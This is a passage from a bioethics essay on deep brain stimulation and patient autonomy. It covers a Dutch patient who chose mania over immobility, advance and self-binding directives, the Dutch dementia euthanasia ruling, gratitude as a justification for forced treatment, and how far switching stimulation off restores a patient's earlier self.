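Glannon compares the Dutch patient's decision to an advance directive, in which a competent person gives instructions for a time when he can no longer decide (discussed in the next section). He notes that, unlike someone who writes a directive before dementia, the patient would lose capacity immediately, but his doctors could restore it by stopping the stimulation. Glannon therefore thinks they must offer to do so later and let him reconsider, unless he refuses such reviews while competent.

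That exception is too generous. Every review would leave the man helpless in bed for a time, so he has a good reason to want few of them. But a refusal he gives before moving to the ward can't take account of what he would think after five years there. He also can't end the treatment by skipping a pill, since DBS patients depend largely on their doctors for the settings, as Leentjens and colleagues point out. If his doctors promised never to ask him again, he would have no way to reverse his choice.

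Glannon considers the objection that despair at being unable to move might have impaired the man's judgment. He finds no obvious sign of this, and adds that even mild depression would not by itself have removed the man's capacity to decide. The original report supports him, since it describes the man's mood as normal when the stimulation was adjusted.

The man was deciding whether to live with immobility and any pain that came with it, so these were also reasons for his choice. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an amputation because her leg hurts is responding to a reason. Her pain would distort her choice only if it kept her from considering anything else.

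People who suddenly become disabled may not foresee how far they will adapt, so the man's doctors had reason to let him try living in a nursing home for some weeks before he chose. This concern would matter more if he had been bedridden for only a few days. He might also have remembered the pleasure of mania better than the damage it did.

Glannon describes the decision as a trade-off between bodily benefit and mental harm, then points out that it involves comparing two kinds of mental harm, the distress of being unable to move and the disruption that mania causes. Competent people weigh these differently. Freud, who had a painful cancer of the mouth for many years, refused anything stronger than aspirin until the very end because he wanted to think clearly. Doctors have no neutral way to show that Freud or this patient was wrong, which is a good reason to let each decide for himself.

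The patient in Ghent shows why doctors should look hard for an alternative before asking a patient to choose between mania and rigidity. His doctors raised his stimulation to 2 volts over seven days, and some weeks later he was sleeping for only an hour or two in the daytime and buying things impulsively. When they turned the device off, the mania disappeared but his rigidity rapidly returned. They then restarted it, raised the voltage more slowly and stopped at 1.5 volts, which controlled his movement symptoms without causing mania.

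Claeys and colleagues also cite a patient whose mania improved after doctors switched the stimulation to a different target. If the Dutch patient could have had such an operation at an acceptable risk, his doctors should have offered it before asking him to choose between two institutions.

Suppose the man has a wife who would rather visit him in a nursing home, where they could still talk properly. She would lose a great deal if he chose mania, and he ought to hear this from her while he is competent. But her wish for his company doesn't entitle her to keep him bedridden. Nyholm and O'Neill, in *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections*, advise families to give patients room to work out what shared values mean to them, because patients can find it alienating when others try to impose values on them.

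Her claim would be much stronger if he planned to come home, because she would then have to live with the chaos and perhaps share the debts, and she could reasonably refuse. So the argument depends partly on his willingness to live on a ward.

The man must live with the decision in a manic state, and Glannon asks whether someone so changed can benefit from a treatment he requested in a different state of mind. He thinks the man could probably still remember being unable to move and would feel relief that he now could. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Glannon distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern a person's deeper values and commitments. He thinks this patient's experiential interests took priority.

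That reasoning works only if life on the ward feels better than life in bed. Mania can be exhausting and frightening as well as pleasant. If the man had spent his days there in terror, that would have been evidence that he had misjudged what he was choosing. His doctors should then have stopped the stimulation and asked him again, even though he lacked the capacity to demand it.

### Did he choose authenticity over autonomy?

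The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer thinks doctors should respect a patient's authenticity as well as his autonomy, by which she means mental competence. In *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), she complained that the literature on DBS had neglected authenticity and alienation, and in *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013) she applied both ideas to the Dutch patient. In his case, autonomy and authenticity might conflict. He was competent only with the stimulation off, but he may have felt authentic only with it on, and may have chosen it because his life without it felt alien.

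Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's interpretation of the man's choice is speculation, because it isn't based on his testimony about how either state felt. Richter is right, since the man might have felt unlike himself while manic and still preferred mania to lying in bed.

Even if Kraemer's guess is correct, both of her principles favour stimulation, because the man competently chose it and it puts him in the state in which he feels authentic. Afterwards he can't be competent and feel authentic at the same time, but his doctors don't have to choose between the two principles. They would have to if he had competently refused stimulation but felt authentic only when manic.

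*Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer, rejects her view that autonomy is the same as competence and argues that it also requires authenticity. This fits cases like Joan's better, since she can reason competently from a liking for risk that may not be her own. But if Kraemer's guess is also right, the Dutch patient was not fully autonomous in either state. His doctors would still have had to choose which answer to follow, and the answer he gave with insight would still have been safer.

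In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self*, Nyholm and O'Neill (2016) say the debate has focused too much on whether patients remain continuous with their past. They identify six features of the everyday idea of a true self and suggest that DBS might sometimes help to restore the true self. They also note that Kraemer doesn't seem to think it is necessarily bad for a patient to become more impulsive. But people tend to see good traits as part of the true self, so few would see the Dutch patient's true self in his megalomania and debts.

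He didn't need to settle this before choosing. People sometimes accept feeling less like themselves in exchange for another benefit, such as relief from pain with a drug that makes them dull and irritable. A competent patient can likewise give up some authenticity to be able to walk.

Leentjens and colleagues suggest asking whether patients experience a change in their narrative identity as disruptive or liberating. This question is sensible for most patients, but a manic patient may call the change liberating because he can't see how it is affecting him.

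### Who is responsible for what he does while manic?

Suppose the man leaves the ward, orders a car he can't afford and hits a nurse who tries to bring him back. In "Did my brain implant make me do it?", Klaming and Haselager raise questions about responsibility and mental competence in such cases. He is still the person who chose stimulation, just as Joan is still the person who booked the cruise, but that doesn't show he is to blame for what he did.

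Losing capacity to decide about treatment doesn't automatically excuse him either, because he might still know that hitting people is wrong. Richter gives the example of a good person brainwashed into doing something bad. She acts intentionally, with beliefs and desires of her own, yet we would not hold her morally responsible. If a manic patient knows what he is doing but finds it much harder to stop himself, he may fall somewhere between her and an ordinary offender.

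Dutch criminal law can accommodate such cases. According to *Legal Insanity in the Netherlands*, it recognises three levels (responsibility, diminished responsibility and insanity) and has no fixed legal criterion for when a mental illness supports an insanity plea.

The man was competent when he chose stimulation and knew what it does to him, so he bears some responsibility for harm he could foresee. A driver who deliberately skips his epilepsy medication is likewise partly responsible for a crash, although he couldn't control the car during the seizure. But the man also took a sensible precaution by agreeing to live where staff could restrain him. The doctors who restored the stimulation shared the duty to prevent harm, for example by arranging for someone else to manage his money before they turned it on.

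### Changing the case

Changing the facts shows how much of the argument depends on capacity. In the table, "off" means any setting low enough to end the mania.

| With stimulation off | With stimulation on | What following capacity implies |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, chooses stimulation | Lacks capacity | Stimulate |
| Competent, refuses stimulation | Lacks capacity, demands stimulation | Do not stimulate |
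| Competent, refuses stimulation | Competent, demands stimulation | Depends on when doctors ask |
| Competent, chooses stimulation | Competent, refuses stimulation | The decision keeps reversing |

The top row is the Dutch case. In the second row, the man shares Freud's priorities and would rather stay in bed with a clear head, but when manic he insists on stimulation. The doctors should leave the stimulation off, for the same reason they turned it on for the real patient. He might feel more like his true self when manic, but mania can produce that feeling whether or not it is accurate. So the argument favours neither movement nor clear thinking.

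If he is competent in both states, doctors can't use capacity to decide between the two answers. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, say a treatment can interfere with later decisions by affecting whether a patient has capacity or by influencing which option he selects. An on/off discrepancy is a difference in a patient's capacity or choices with the stimulator on and with it off. The Dutch patient's capacity differed between the two states, while Joan might have capacity in both but choose differently.

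Suppose Joan wants to stay on high stimulation whenever it is high and on low stimulation whenever it is low. If her neurologist follows her latest competent decision, the outcome depends on which setting she was on when he asked. The case in the bottom row is worse. A patient who can't bear his immobility asks for stimulation, is frightened by what it does to him and asks the doctors to stop it, then can't bear his immobility again. Each decision is competent, but the doctors can't follow them all without switching the stimulation on and off indefinitely.

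Doctors would have to look at something besides capacity, such as which choice fits the values the patient has held for years, or whether he still accepts his reasons for it when he is in the other state. Meier and D'Sa think doctors can use the reversibility of DBS to find out which preferences are more authentic. A later section discusses this proposal.

On the facts reported, the Dutch doctors were right to honour the man's choice, provided they had exhausted the alternatives and kept offering him the chance to change his mind. Few patients will face his decision, because mania after DBS is uncommon and usually passes. Joan's situation is probably more typical. A capacity test won't settle it, but an instruction she gave before her operation might. She told her surgeon to turn the stimulation down if she became careless with money.

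## When earlier and later wishes conflict, which should be followed?

Joan has become careless with money, but she no longer wants the surgeon to follow her earlier instruction to turn the stimulation down. Precedent autonomy is the authority that a person's earlier competent wishes keep after she loses capacity or changes. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for dementia, in which the patient will never recover and say which wish she stands by.

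### Margo's directive

Margo had Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, noticed that she read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem able to remember people's names. He also called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, and antibiotics would let her go on enjoying her days.

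Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should follow her directive. He relies on the distinction between experiential and critical interests that Glannon applied to the Dutch DBS patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses two examples to show how these interests differ over time. Experiential interests lapse when the person can no longer enjoy what she wanted, so giving a grown woman the doll she wanted at six does nothing for her. Critical interests can be satisfied without the person feeling anything, so a sailor who loves his wooden boat has an interest in its being preserved even after his death. Margo had a critical interest in not ending her life in a state she found degrading. According to Dworkin, she still has that interest although she can no longer understand it, and it matters more than her pleasure in the novel.

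Dworkin (1986) had already made a second argument, from autonomy, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. He concludes that autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, including the years after they lose competence. He notes that we respect the choice of a smoker who admits that smoking is bad for him, so we must have some reason to let people make seemingly bad decisions besides the fact that they usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, Margo's directive would count for little, because she wrote it before she knew what dementia was like.

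Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it. In one version, the man is dying, finds that he wants to live and asks for a transfusion. In the other, he asks for one while deranged by an accident. Dworkin would give blood to the first man but not the second. Both would be appalled afterwards, but only the first is competent to change his mind. In his view, an earlier decision therefore stands until the person revokes it while competent.

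Dworkin admits that his view has harsh consequences. If a patient with severe dementia pleads for treatment she once refused in writing, her right to autonomy requires doctors to deny it. They may have other reasons to treat her, such as compassion, but doing so would violate her autonomy. He also limits this right to people who made a decision about the situation they are now in. A family can't replace that decision by arguing that their mother was always active and would have hated living this way.

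### The interests of the present patient

The American law professor Rebecca Dresser objects that doctors can affect only Margo's present and future. If her earlier interests go unmet, that is unfortunate, but nobody can go back and satisfy them. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society's duties to protect people living with disabilities, including dementia, limit what a directive can control.

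Dworkin's example of the sailor fairly answers the claim that past interests can't be satisfied. But preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following the directive would deprive Margo of the rest of her life.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but disputes his description of the patients. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she argues that some people with dementia can still form critical interests and have some capacity for autonomy. She separates two abilities that Dworkin treats as one, holding a value and working out how to act on it. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care deeply about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks the first ability is what gives the woman authority over her own treatment, and that other people can help with the second.

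Other critics set a lower standard. Seana Shiffrin thinks it is enough that a patient can make choices and control her experience through them. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to present autonomy because of the sense of liberty it gives them. A defender of Dworkin can answer that choosing between two puddings matters much less than living by a conviction, and this seems right. Margo's ability to make such small choices is a reason to let her make them, but a weak reason to cancel a directive.

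On Jaworska's view, Margo's doctors need to know what she values as well as whether she is happy. If she waits for her daughter every Sunday and grieves when the daughter doesn't come, she still values something she can have only by staying alive. Jaworska goes further in her encyclopedia entry, arguing that an interest in survival can outweigh the earlier person's interest in a fitting end to her life story, because a few years of senility can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well.

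That argument is persuasive for a short course of antibiotics, but much less so for major surgery or a feeding tube, which might frighten Margo every day because she can't understand what they are for. In those cases, her present interests may also support following the directive.

### Weakened continuity and Parfit's Russian

Dresser also objects that severe dementia may break the psychological connections that make someone the same person over time. If so, the woman who signed the directive has no more right to decide Margo's treatment than a stranger. Dworkin thinks personal identity survives even the most serious dementia, and concedes that many of his conclusions would not hold if it didn't.

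The objection can be made even if the same individual survives. Jeff McMahan accepts that she does, but argues that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as the psychological connections do. The earlier Margo then has less stake in what happens to the later one. This is a problem for directives in general, because people write them for the conditions in which the connection will be weakest. McMahan still sides with the earlier person when the later one has lost the capacities of a person, partly because the earlier person's interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living, which Dresser and Jaworska would deny.

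Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the conflict can arise without any illness. In his example, a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man he has become as someone else. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

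Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that the promise still binds her, because she made it to the young man and the older one can't release her from it. Many readers agree, but perhaps partly because they sympathize with the peasants. Suppose a greedy young heir made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and at fifty he wanted to feed the village. Few people would tell her to keep that promise. So an earlier wish doesn't have authority just because it came first or because the person planned ahead to protect it.

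Joan is more like the Russian than like Margo, because she probably still has capacity. Under Dworkin's rule, her refusal revokes her earlier instruction, as the first Jehovah's Witness revoked his. Her surgeon can still treat the instruction as evidence of what she cared about before the stimulation could influence her.

### The Dutch euthanasia ruling

Judges in the Netherlands had to choose between an earlier and a later wish. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor carried out euthanasia on a 74-year-old woman, according to the Associated Press (2020). She had left a written statement of her wishes in case she developed advanced dementia and entered a nursing home.

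Later, however, the woman said several times that she didn't want to die, according to a medical file quoted by Pans (2022) in material for a doctors' workshop. About six weeks before her death, someone asked whether she minded having dementia, and she didn't recognise the word. When asked whether she would rather be dead, she said yes, if she became ill, but not yet. This could mean that she wanted to live, or that she agreed with her own directive but didn't know she was already ill.

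Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a district court acquitted her in 2019. A medical disciplinary body had already warned her, partly because it thought doctors had no room to interpret the written request. The procurator general, a senior legal officer, then took both cases to the Dutch Supreme Court to settle the law for future patients. The court upheld the acquittal and set the warning aside (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020).

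The court's summary of its judgment (Dutch Supreme Court (2020)) lists what a doctor needs before following such a request:

- The patient must have specifically asked for euthanasia in the event that advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. The doctor may interpret her wording in the light of other evidence of what she intended.
- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Dementia can cause such suffering without any other illness.
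- The doctor should consult two independent physicians instead of one.
- Nothing the patient says or does may show that her actual condition differs from the one she described.

Under the ruling, the written request overrides what a patient says once she can no longer form a will, but it doesn't override her present welfare. A contented Margo would not qualify for euthanasia, whatever she had signed, because she isn't suffering. Dworkin's example concerned refusing treatment, though, and a court could reasonably demand more before letting a doctor end a life than before letting one withhold antibiotics. Dutch doctors may follow such a request but don't have to, and few had done so before the ruling. Medical Xpress (2020) reports fewer than 20 cases of euthanasia in advanced dementia between 2002 and the 2019 trial.

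### Self-binding directives

In bipolar disorder, unlike dementia, capacity usually returns. A woman may have been manic three times, know how each episode began, and expect to refuse help during a fourth. In most countries, doctors can't compel her to accept treatment until she poses a serious risk to health or safety. By then she may have emptied her bank account, as Ruhr University Bochum (2023) notes in explaining self-binding directives.

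A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, is an advance instruction to treat someone even if she refuses during a later episode. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The Netherlands has recognised such directives in law since 2008 and revised its rules in 2020. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, and van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe how they work:

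1. While she is well, the patient writes the directive with her clinicians. It names the signs that should trigger it and the care she agrees to. One Dutch patient's directive calls for immediate admission and a specified drug if she becomes manic or stops her medication.
2. Psychiatrists assess whether she has capacity to make the directive, and review it.
3. When the signs appear, a relative or clinician reports them. The patient can't revoke the directive in the circumstances she wrote it for.
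4. Her clinicians ask a court to authorise compulsory care. They don't have to show the serious harm that Dutch law otherwise demands.
5. They admit and treat her, over her objections if necessary.
6. After she recovers, she and her clinicians discuss how it went and update the directive.

Under Dutch law, a competent psychiatric patient can let doctors intervene sooner by requesting compulsory treatment in advance, but she can't reliably prevent it by refusing in advance. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors may override her refusal if she later meets the legal criteria for involuntary care.

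The fourth step often causes trouble. A patient can become severely manic within days, but a nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues that a court authorisation took longer than the three days he or she had expected, although everyone involved agreed on it. Berghmans and van der Zanden had already warned in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules would defeat the purpose of giving patients more control. Van Melle and colleagues want a judge to hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

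The third step is hard for a different reason. One patient's directive permits "a bit of excitement", but she found it hard to say where that ended and the first stage of mania began. If clinicians act too early, they will overrule someone who still has capacity, which would put her in the Russian's position. In another case, a sister correctly warned that the patient was becoming ill, but staff had seen the patient the day before and thought nothing was wrong.

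Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. Some thought a directive could even prevent compulsory care by reminding a patient of what she wanted when well. The interviewees had chosen to use directives, so they were likely to favour them. Few Dutch patients have one.

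For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed a much larger group through the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder whose answers they analysed, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it. The researchers also examined the reasons that 565 of these people gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. One wrote that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me".

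Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking when unwell can still be valid. One enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, but expected psychiatrists never to believe it. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". About half the opponents had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date.

The survey can't show what most people with bipolar disorder think. Bipolar UK sent it to 20,134 people, and fewer than 6 per cent completed it. The question also began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But the results do count against the view of the UN committee on disability rights that involuntary treatment should be abolished altogether, because many of the people the committee means to protect would like to be able to ask for it.

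Later research has continued to collect opinions. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), for example, compares three European countries. There still seems to be no controlled trial of whether these directives prevent debts, suicides or long hospital stays.

### The thank-you theory

Most patients in crisis have left no directive. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone suggested that doctors might justify treating them by the gratitude they would feel after recovering, an idea now known as the thank-you theory. (The tests courts apply to forced medication come later.)

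Researchers can test the theory's prediction. In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues followed about 2,300 involuntary patients in 11 European countries. After one month, 39 to 71 per cent of patients, depending on the country, thought their admission had been right. After three months, 46 to 86 per cent did. In *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* (2009), Owen, David and colleagues found that most patients who regained capacity approved of the treatment they had received.

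Many patients later approve of their involuntary admission, but in some countries about half still did not after three months. The true approval rate may be lower, because roughly three in ten patients in the European study had dropped out by then, and people who resent a hospital have little reason to keep talking to researchers. Doctors therefore can't assume that a patient they admit involuntarily will be grateful.

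Even if every patient were grateful, the theory would have a deeper problem. Treatment may have changed the person who is now giving her approval. Suppose half of all forced treatments are right for the patient. If 80 per cent of rightly treated patients approve afterwards and only 20 per cent of wrongly treated ones do, the chance that treatment was right for a patient who approves is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

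Now suppose the treatment itself makes people content with what has happened to them, so that 80 per cent of the wrongly treated also approve. The chance that she was rightly treated falls to 0.5, the same as before anyone asked her, so her approval, though still sincere, is no longer evidence that the treatment was right.

Resentment raises a similar difficulty. If a psychiatrist takes a patient's thanks as proof that the treatment was right and her anger as a sign that she is still ill, nothing she says can count as evidence against his decision to treat her.

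Dworkin's example of two Jehovah's Witnesses suggests that later approval isn't what justifies forced treatment. Doctors can predict regret in both men, but should overrule only the deranged one. Similarly, a competent smoker might be grateful in ten years if someone locked him up until he quit, but that wouldn't make it permissible to lock him up. Defenders of forced treatment need to show that the patient lacks capacity now. Her likely gratitude can at most help them decide what is best for her.

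### What could break the circle?

Later approval counts for more when it is supported by evidence the treatment could not have influenced. A self-binding directive can provide such evidence. If a woman writes one before a manic episode asking for treatment, refuses treatment while manic and approves of it afterwards, the treatment can't have caused her original request. This support isn't perfect, because she may have been taking a mood stabiliser when she wrote the directive, but it is much better than gratitude alone. The preference reversals described for addiction follow the same pattern, except that a drinker may be competent when he changes his mind.

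Researchers could also ask people who went through similar episodes without forced treatment. If they too wish that someone had stepped in, forced treatment can't have produced their wish. The survey by Gergel and colleagues provides tentative evidence of this. About 80 per cent of respondents who didn't report having been detained supported self-binding, compared with 85 per cent of those who did. Many in the first group had probably taken medication voluntarily, so the comparison is rough.

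A patient's reasons for approving or disapproving of her treatment matter, as well as her conclusion. If she says after a manic episode that the hospital saved her marriage, she is appealing to something she cared about before she became ill, and her husband can confirm that she did. But a patient who can say only that she feels wonderful now is giving a reason that would apply after any pleasant change to her brain.

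The circularity is therefore least serious in bipolar disorder, where treatment mostly restores values that others already know the person held. It is most serious where a treatment gives someone values she never had, as DBS for anorexia might, because no earlier judgment supports the new one. The Dutch patient who chose mania avoided this problem by deciding with the stimulation off, although he had felt the effects of stimulation for years.

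Joan's present satisfaction has no such support, since she foresaw this change before the operation and rejected it. Her surgeon can't impose her old instruction on her while she has capacity, but he can read it to her and ask what has changed. If she says she has put the grandchildren's money somewhere she can't touch it and is spending only her own share, she might well have agreed to that before the operation. An answer that she has never felt better would show him only the stimulator's effect on her mood.

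## How much does it matter that stimulation can be switched off?

Joan's neurologist can do something that Margo's doctors could not. He can turn the stimulation down for a while and ask her again about the money. Doctors often call DBS reversible for this reason, which reassures people who worry about changes in personality. But "reversible" can mean three things:

- The current can stop.
- The psychological effects of the current can fade.
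- The patient can go back to the life she had before.

Switching off the device would immediately stop the current in Joan's brain, but her caution might take hours to return, or return only in part. Her savings would still be gone, and her husband would still remember the past year.

### What remains after the current stops

Devan Stahl and colleagues argued that psychiatric DBS should face the same legal safeguards as surgery that destroys brain tissue, and disputed the claim that DBS is reversible. Pugh's reply, in *No going back?* (2019), concedes much of their evidence. Inserting the electrodes leaves a small amount of scarring. Two patients given DBS for chronic pain developed epilepsy. Some people with dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, had stimulation for more than four and a half years and stayed better after it was switched off, perhaps because their brains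 had reorganised. Nobody has enough long-term data to rule out other lasting effects.

Pugh answers that permanence alone shows little about how serious an effect is. A scar from minor surgery and the loss of a leg are both permanent, but they are hardly comparable. He isn't much troubled by the lasting benefit in dystonia, because patients have years to get used to the effects or stop before any become permanent. That is less reassuring for personality changes, because a woman who likes being reckless has no reason to stop before the change becomes fixed.

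The treatments differ most in how soon a doctor can find out what a patient is like without them. The table summarises Meier and D'Sa's comparison on this point.

| Treatment | How soon the effects fade | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery that destroys tissue | Mostly never | The destroyed tissue and scarring |
| Drug with a long half-life | Weeks | Changes in the brain, withdrawal symptoms for a time |
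| Short-acting drug, such as methylphenidate | Hours to days | Changes in the brain, withdrawal symptoms for a time |
| DBS | Up to a few hours for most effects | Scarring, perhaps lasting changes in nerve connections |

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of it. After five half-lives, about 3 per cent of the drug is left. That takes 20 hours if the half-life is four hours, but ten weeks if it is two weeks. Few patients with newly diagnosed cancer could wait ten weeks to find out what they would choose without their medication.

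Washout is the time an effect takes to fade after treatment stops. One of the studies Meier and D'Sa cite on washout in DBS measured how soon slow movement returned. Mood and spending may take a different amount of time to change back, so Joan's neurologist might learn more about her stiffness than about her values from an afternoon with the device off.

Pugh also distinguishes temporary changes from changes a person can start and stop at will. A cold is temporary, but the sufferer can't choose when it ends. He calls the controllable kind "full-blooded" reversibility, and most of his case for DBS depends on it.

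Well-being alone doesn't settle whether reversibility is an advantage, because a permanent harm is worse than a temporary one, but a permanent benefit is better than one that depends on a battery. Pugh finds a stronger reason to value reversibility in autonomy, since a patient with DBS can keep deciding about her treatment as she learns what it does to her. If she accepted a one-in-ten risk of a side effect and then develops it, she can still act on her wish to avoid it. She can also try what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience without committing herself to it for life, as the Dutch patient did before he chose mania.

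Being able to switch stimulation off matters most in psychiatry. In Parkinson's disease, trials have found that DBS improves function more than destructive surgery and has fewer adverse effects, but when Pugh wrote, nobody had published a comparison for psychiatric disorders. He and his colleagues had already argued that research on anorexia should put DBS first. Zrinzo, Wilson and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *The Real Moral Obligation Is to Pursue Every Possible Avenue*, pointing out that severe, enduring anorexia has the highest mortality of any mental disorder. If destroying tissue turned out to save more of these patients than DBS, being able to switch DBS off would not make up for the additional deaths.

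### A taste that followed the current

Mr B., the man with OCD who called himself "Mr B. II" under stimulation, had a preference for Johnny Cash's music that followed the current unusually closely. According to Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, he received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens after 46 years of illness. Within six months his symptoms had fallen from extremely severe to mild. Around then, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio.

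For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, but had not cared much about music. With stimulation, he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, never tiring of it. Whenever his stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

Mr B.'s old taste in music returned each time the stimulation was interrupted, so the current was very probably sustaining the new one. It may have done so indirectly. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the music may have suited his new image of himself, since he had become much more confident and felt like the hero of a film when he listened to Cash. The evidence comes from a single patient, and the interruptions were accidents rather than a blinded test.

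A preference that depends on the current can still be a person's own. Mr B.'s confidence probably depended on the current too, and few people would tell him that it belonged to the device. But his case does show how a change can be reversible in the second sense and not the third. If he had left his wife for someone he met through his new interest in Johnny Cash, a flat battery would have restored his old taste in music but not his marriage.

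### Asking the same patient twice

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to use the reversibility of stimulation when a patient with a stimulator has to decide about another treatment. They call it a *threshold effect* if stimulation gives her decision-making capacity or takes it away, and a *supra-threshold effect* if she has capacity either way but chooses differently with stimulation on than with it off.

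Stimulation can move a patient across the threshold for capacity in either direction. The Dutch patient had capacity only with the device off, while Margaret, a fictional 52-year-old with epilepsy, has it only with the device on, because her seizures otherwise make it hard for her to retain and weigh information. Doctors therefore can't assume that a patient thinks most clearly without stimulation. Meier and D'Sa say that if a patient lacks capacity in one state, doctors should try the other at least once, however slim the chance of success. That is too strong as a general rule because, as they acknowledge, switching off a device that treats a psychiatric disorder could cause extreme distress or put someone in danger.

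If the patient has capacity, the doctor may offer, but not require, a second consultation with the stimulation in the other state (on or off). She can refuse and still make her own decision about treatment. If she accepts and gives the same answer twice, nobody needs to investigate further. If her answers differ, she has an on/off discrepancy.

Meier and D'Sa illustrate this with another fictional patient, called Ruth (not the chemistry teacher who took psilocybin). Stimulation helps her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She now has bowel cancer, and her surgeons offer two operations. The simpler one creates a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, which would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place. In the harder one, the surgeons would try to remove the cancer, which could prolong her life but would mean a longer recovery. Ruth has capacity at both of her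 consultations. At the first, with the device on, she is pessimistic and can't face the harder operation. At the second, with the device off, she feels more confident and leans towards having it.

Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to settle such a discrepancy and do not rank them. They would work out as follows for Ruth:

1. **Follow the choice she makes in her usual state.** Her device is normally on, so she has the simpler operation. She will probably live with the result in the same state, which makes her more likely to go on accepting it. But her neurologist might later lower the current, and she would then have to live with a choice she made in a gloom that had since lifted.
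2. **Follow her latest choice.** She has the harder operation, because the consultation with the device off came second. If the surgeons had held the two consultations in the opposite order, she would have the simpler one.
3. **Follow her earliest choice.** She has the simpler operation, again because of the order of the appointments. She made this choice when she had had the least time to think. It would also need a change in the law, because a patient with capacity can't be bound by an earlier decision.
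4. **Confront her with her reasons from the other state.** The surgeons write down word for word why she prefers the simpler operation. After washout, she decides again and gives her reasons, and only then reads the earlier ones. To be fair to both states, they must turn the device back on and show her the reasons she gave with it off. She might then recognise her pessimism, or she might decide that she had been naive about the recovery.
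5. **Redesign the options.** The surgeons might offer the harder operation with more help at home, and agree in advance to form a stoma if they couldn't remove the cancer. If Ruth accepts this in both states, the discrepancy disappears. But they must leave her a real choice, and not narrow the options until she can only agree to a plan they have made for her.

Showing Ruth the reasons she gave with the device on and with it off seems the fairest approach, but it may not produce agreement. Suppose she has read both sets and still wants the simpler operation with the device on and the harder one with it off. Another consultation can't settle the matter, because she will attend it either with stimulation or without. Without it she has untreated Parkinson's disease, which is not a neutral condition for making decisions. An intermediate setting would only add a third opinion. She would also remember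 the earlier consultations, so switching the device off can't return her to how she was before she used it.

Someone else could judge which choice fits Ruth's life better, but a surgeon who met her last month doesn't know her well enough. A sister might, though Ruth would have to agree to involve her, and the sister would have her own wishes.

Even so, one of Ruth's two answers may be better than the other. The surgeons can ask her in each state how likely she thinks she is to survive the harder operation. If she says "probably not" with the device on, and their own estimate is 95 per cent, her low mood has distorted her view of the facts, and they can see this without having to identify a neutral mood. It is more difficult to choose between the answers if she gives the same estimate both times but minds the risk more with the device on. The surgeons could then ask how she handled frightening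 decisions before she had the implant.

Her neurologist should also try to relieve the low mood, which is an unwanted side effect. If he finds a setting that lets her move without making her gloomy, her usual state will change, and her answer in that state may change too. If no such setting exists, her latest competent decision legally prevails. The surgeons should ask her again shortly before the operation and tell her beforehand whether the device will be on.

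### Who controls the switch?

Pugh's argument from autonomy depends on the patient having some control over when stimulation starts and stops. In practice, other people have much of that control.

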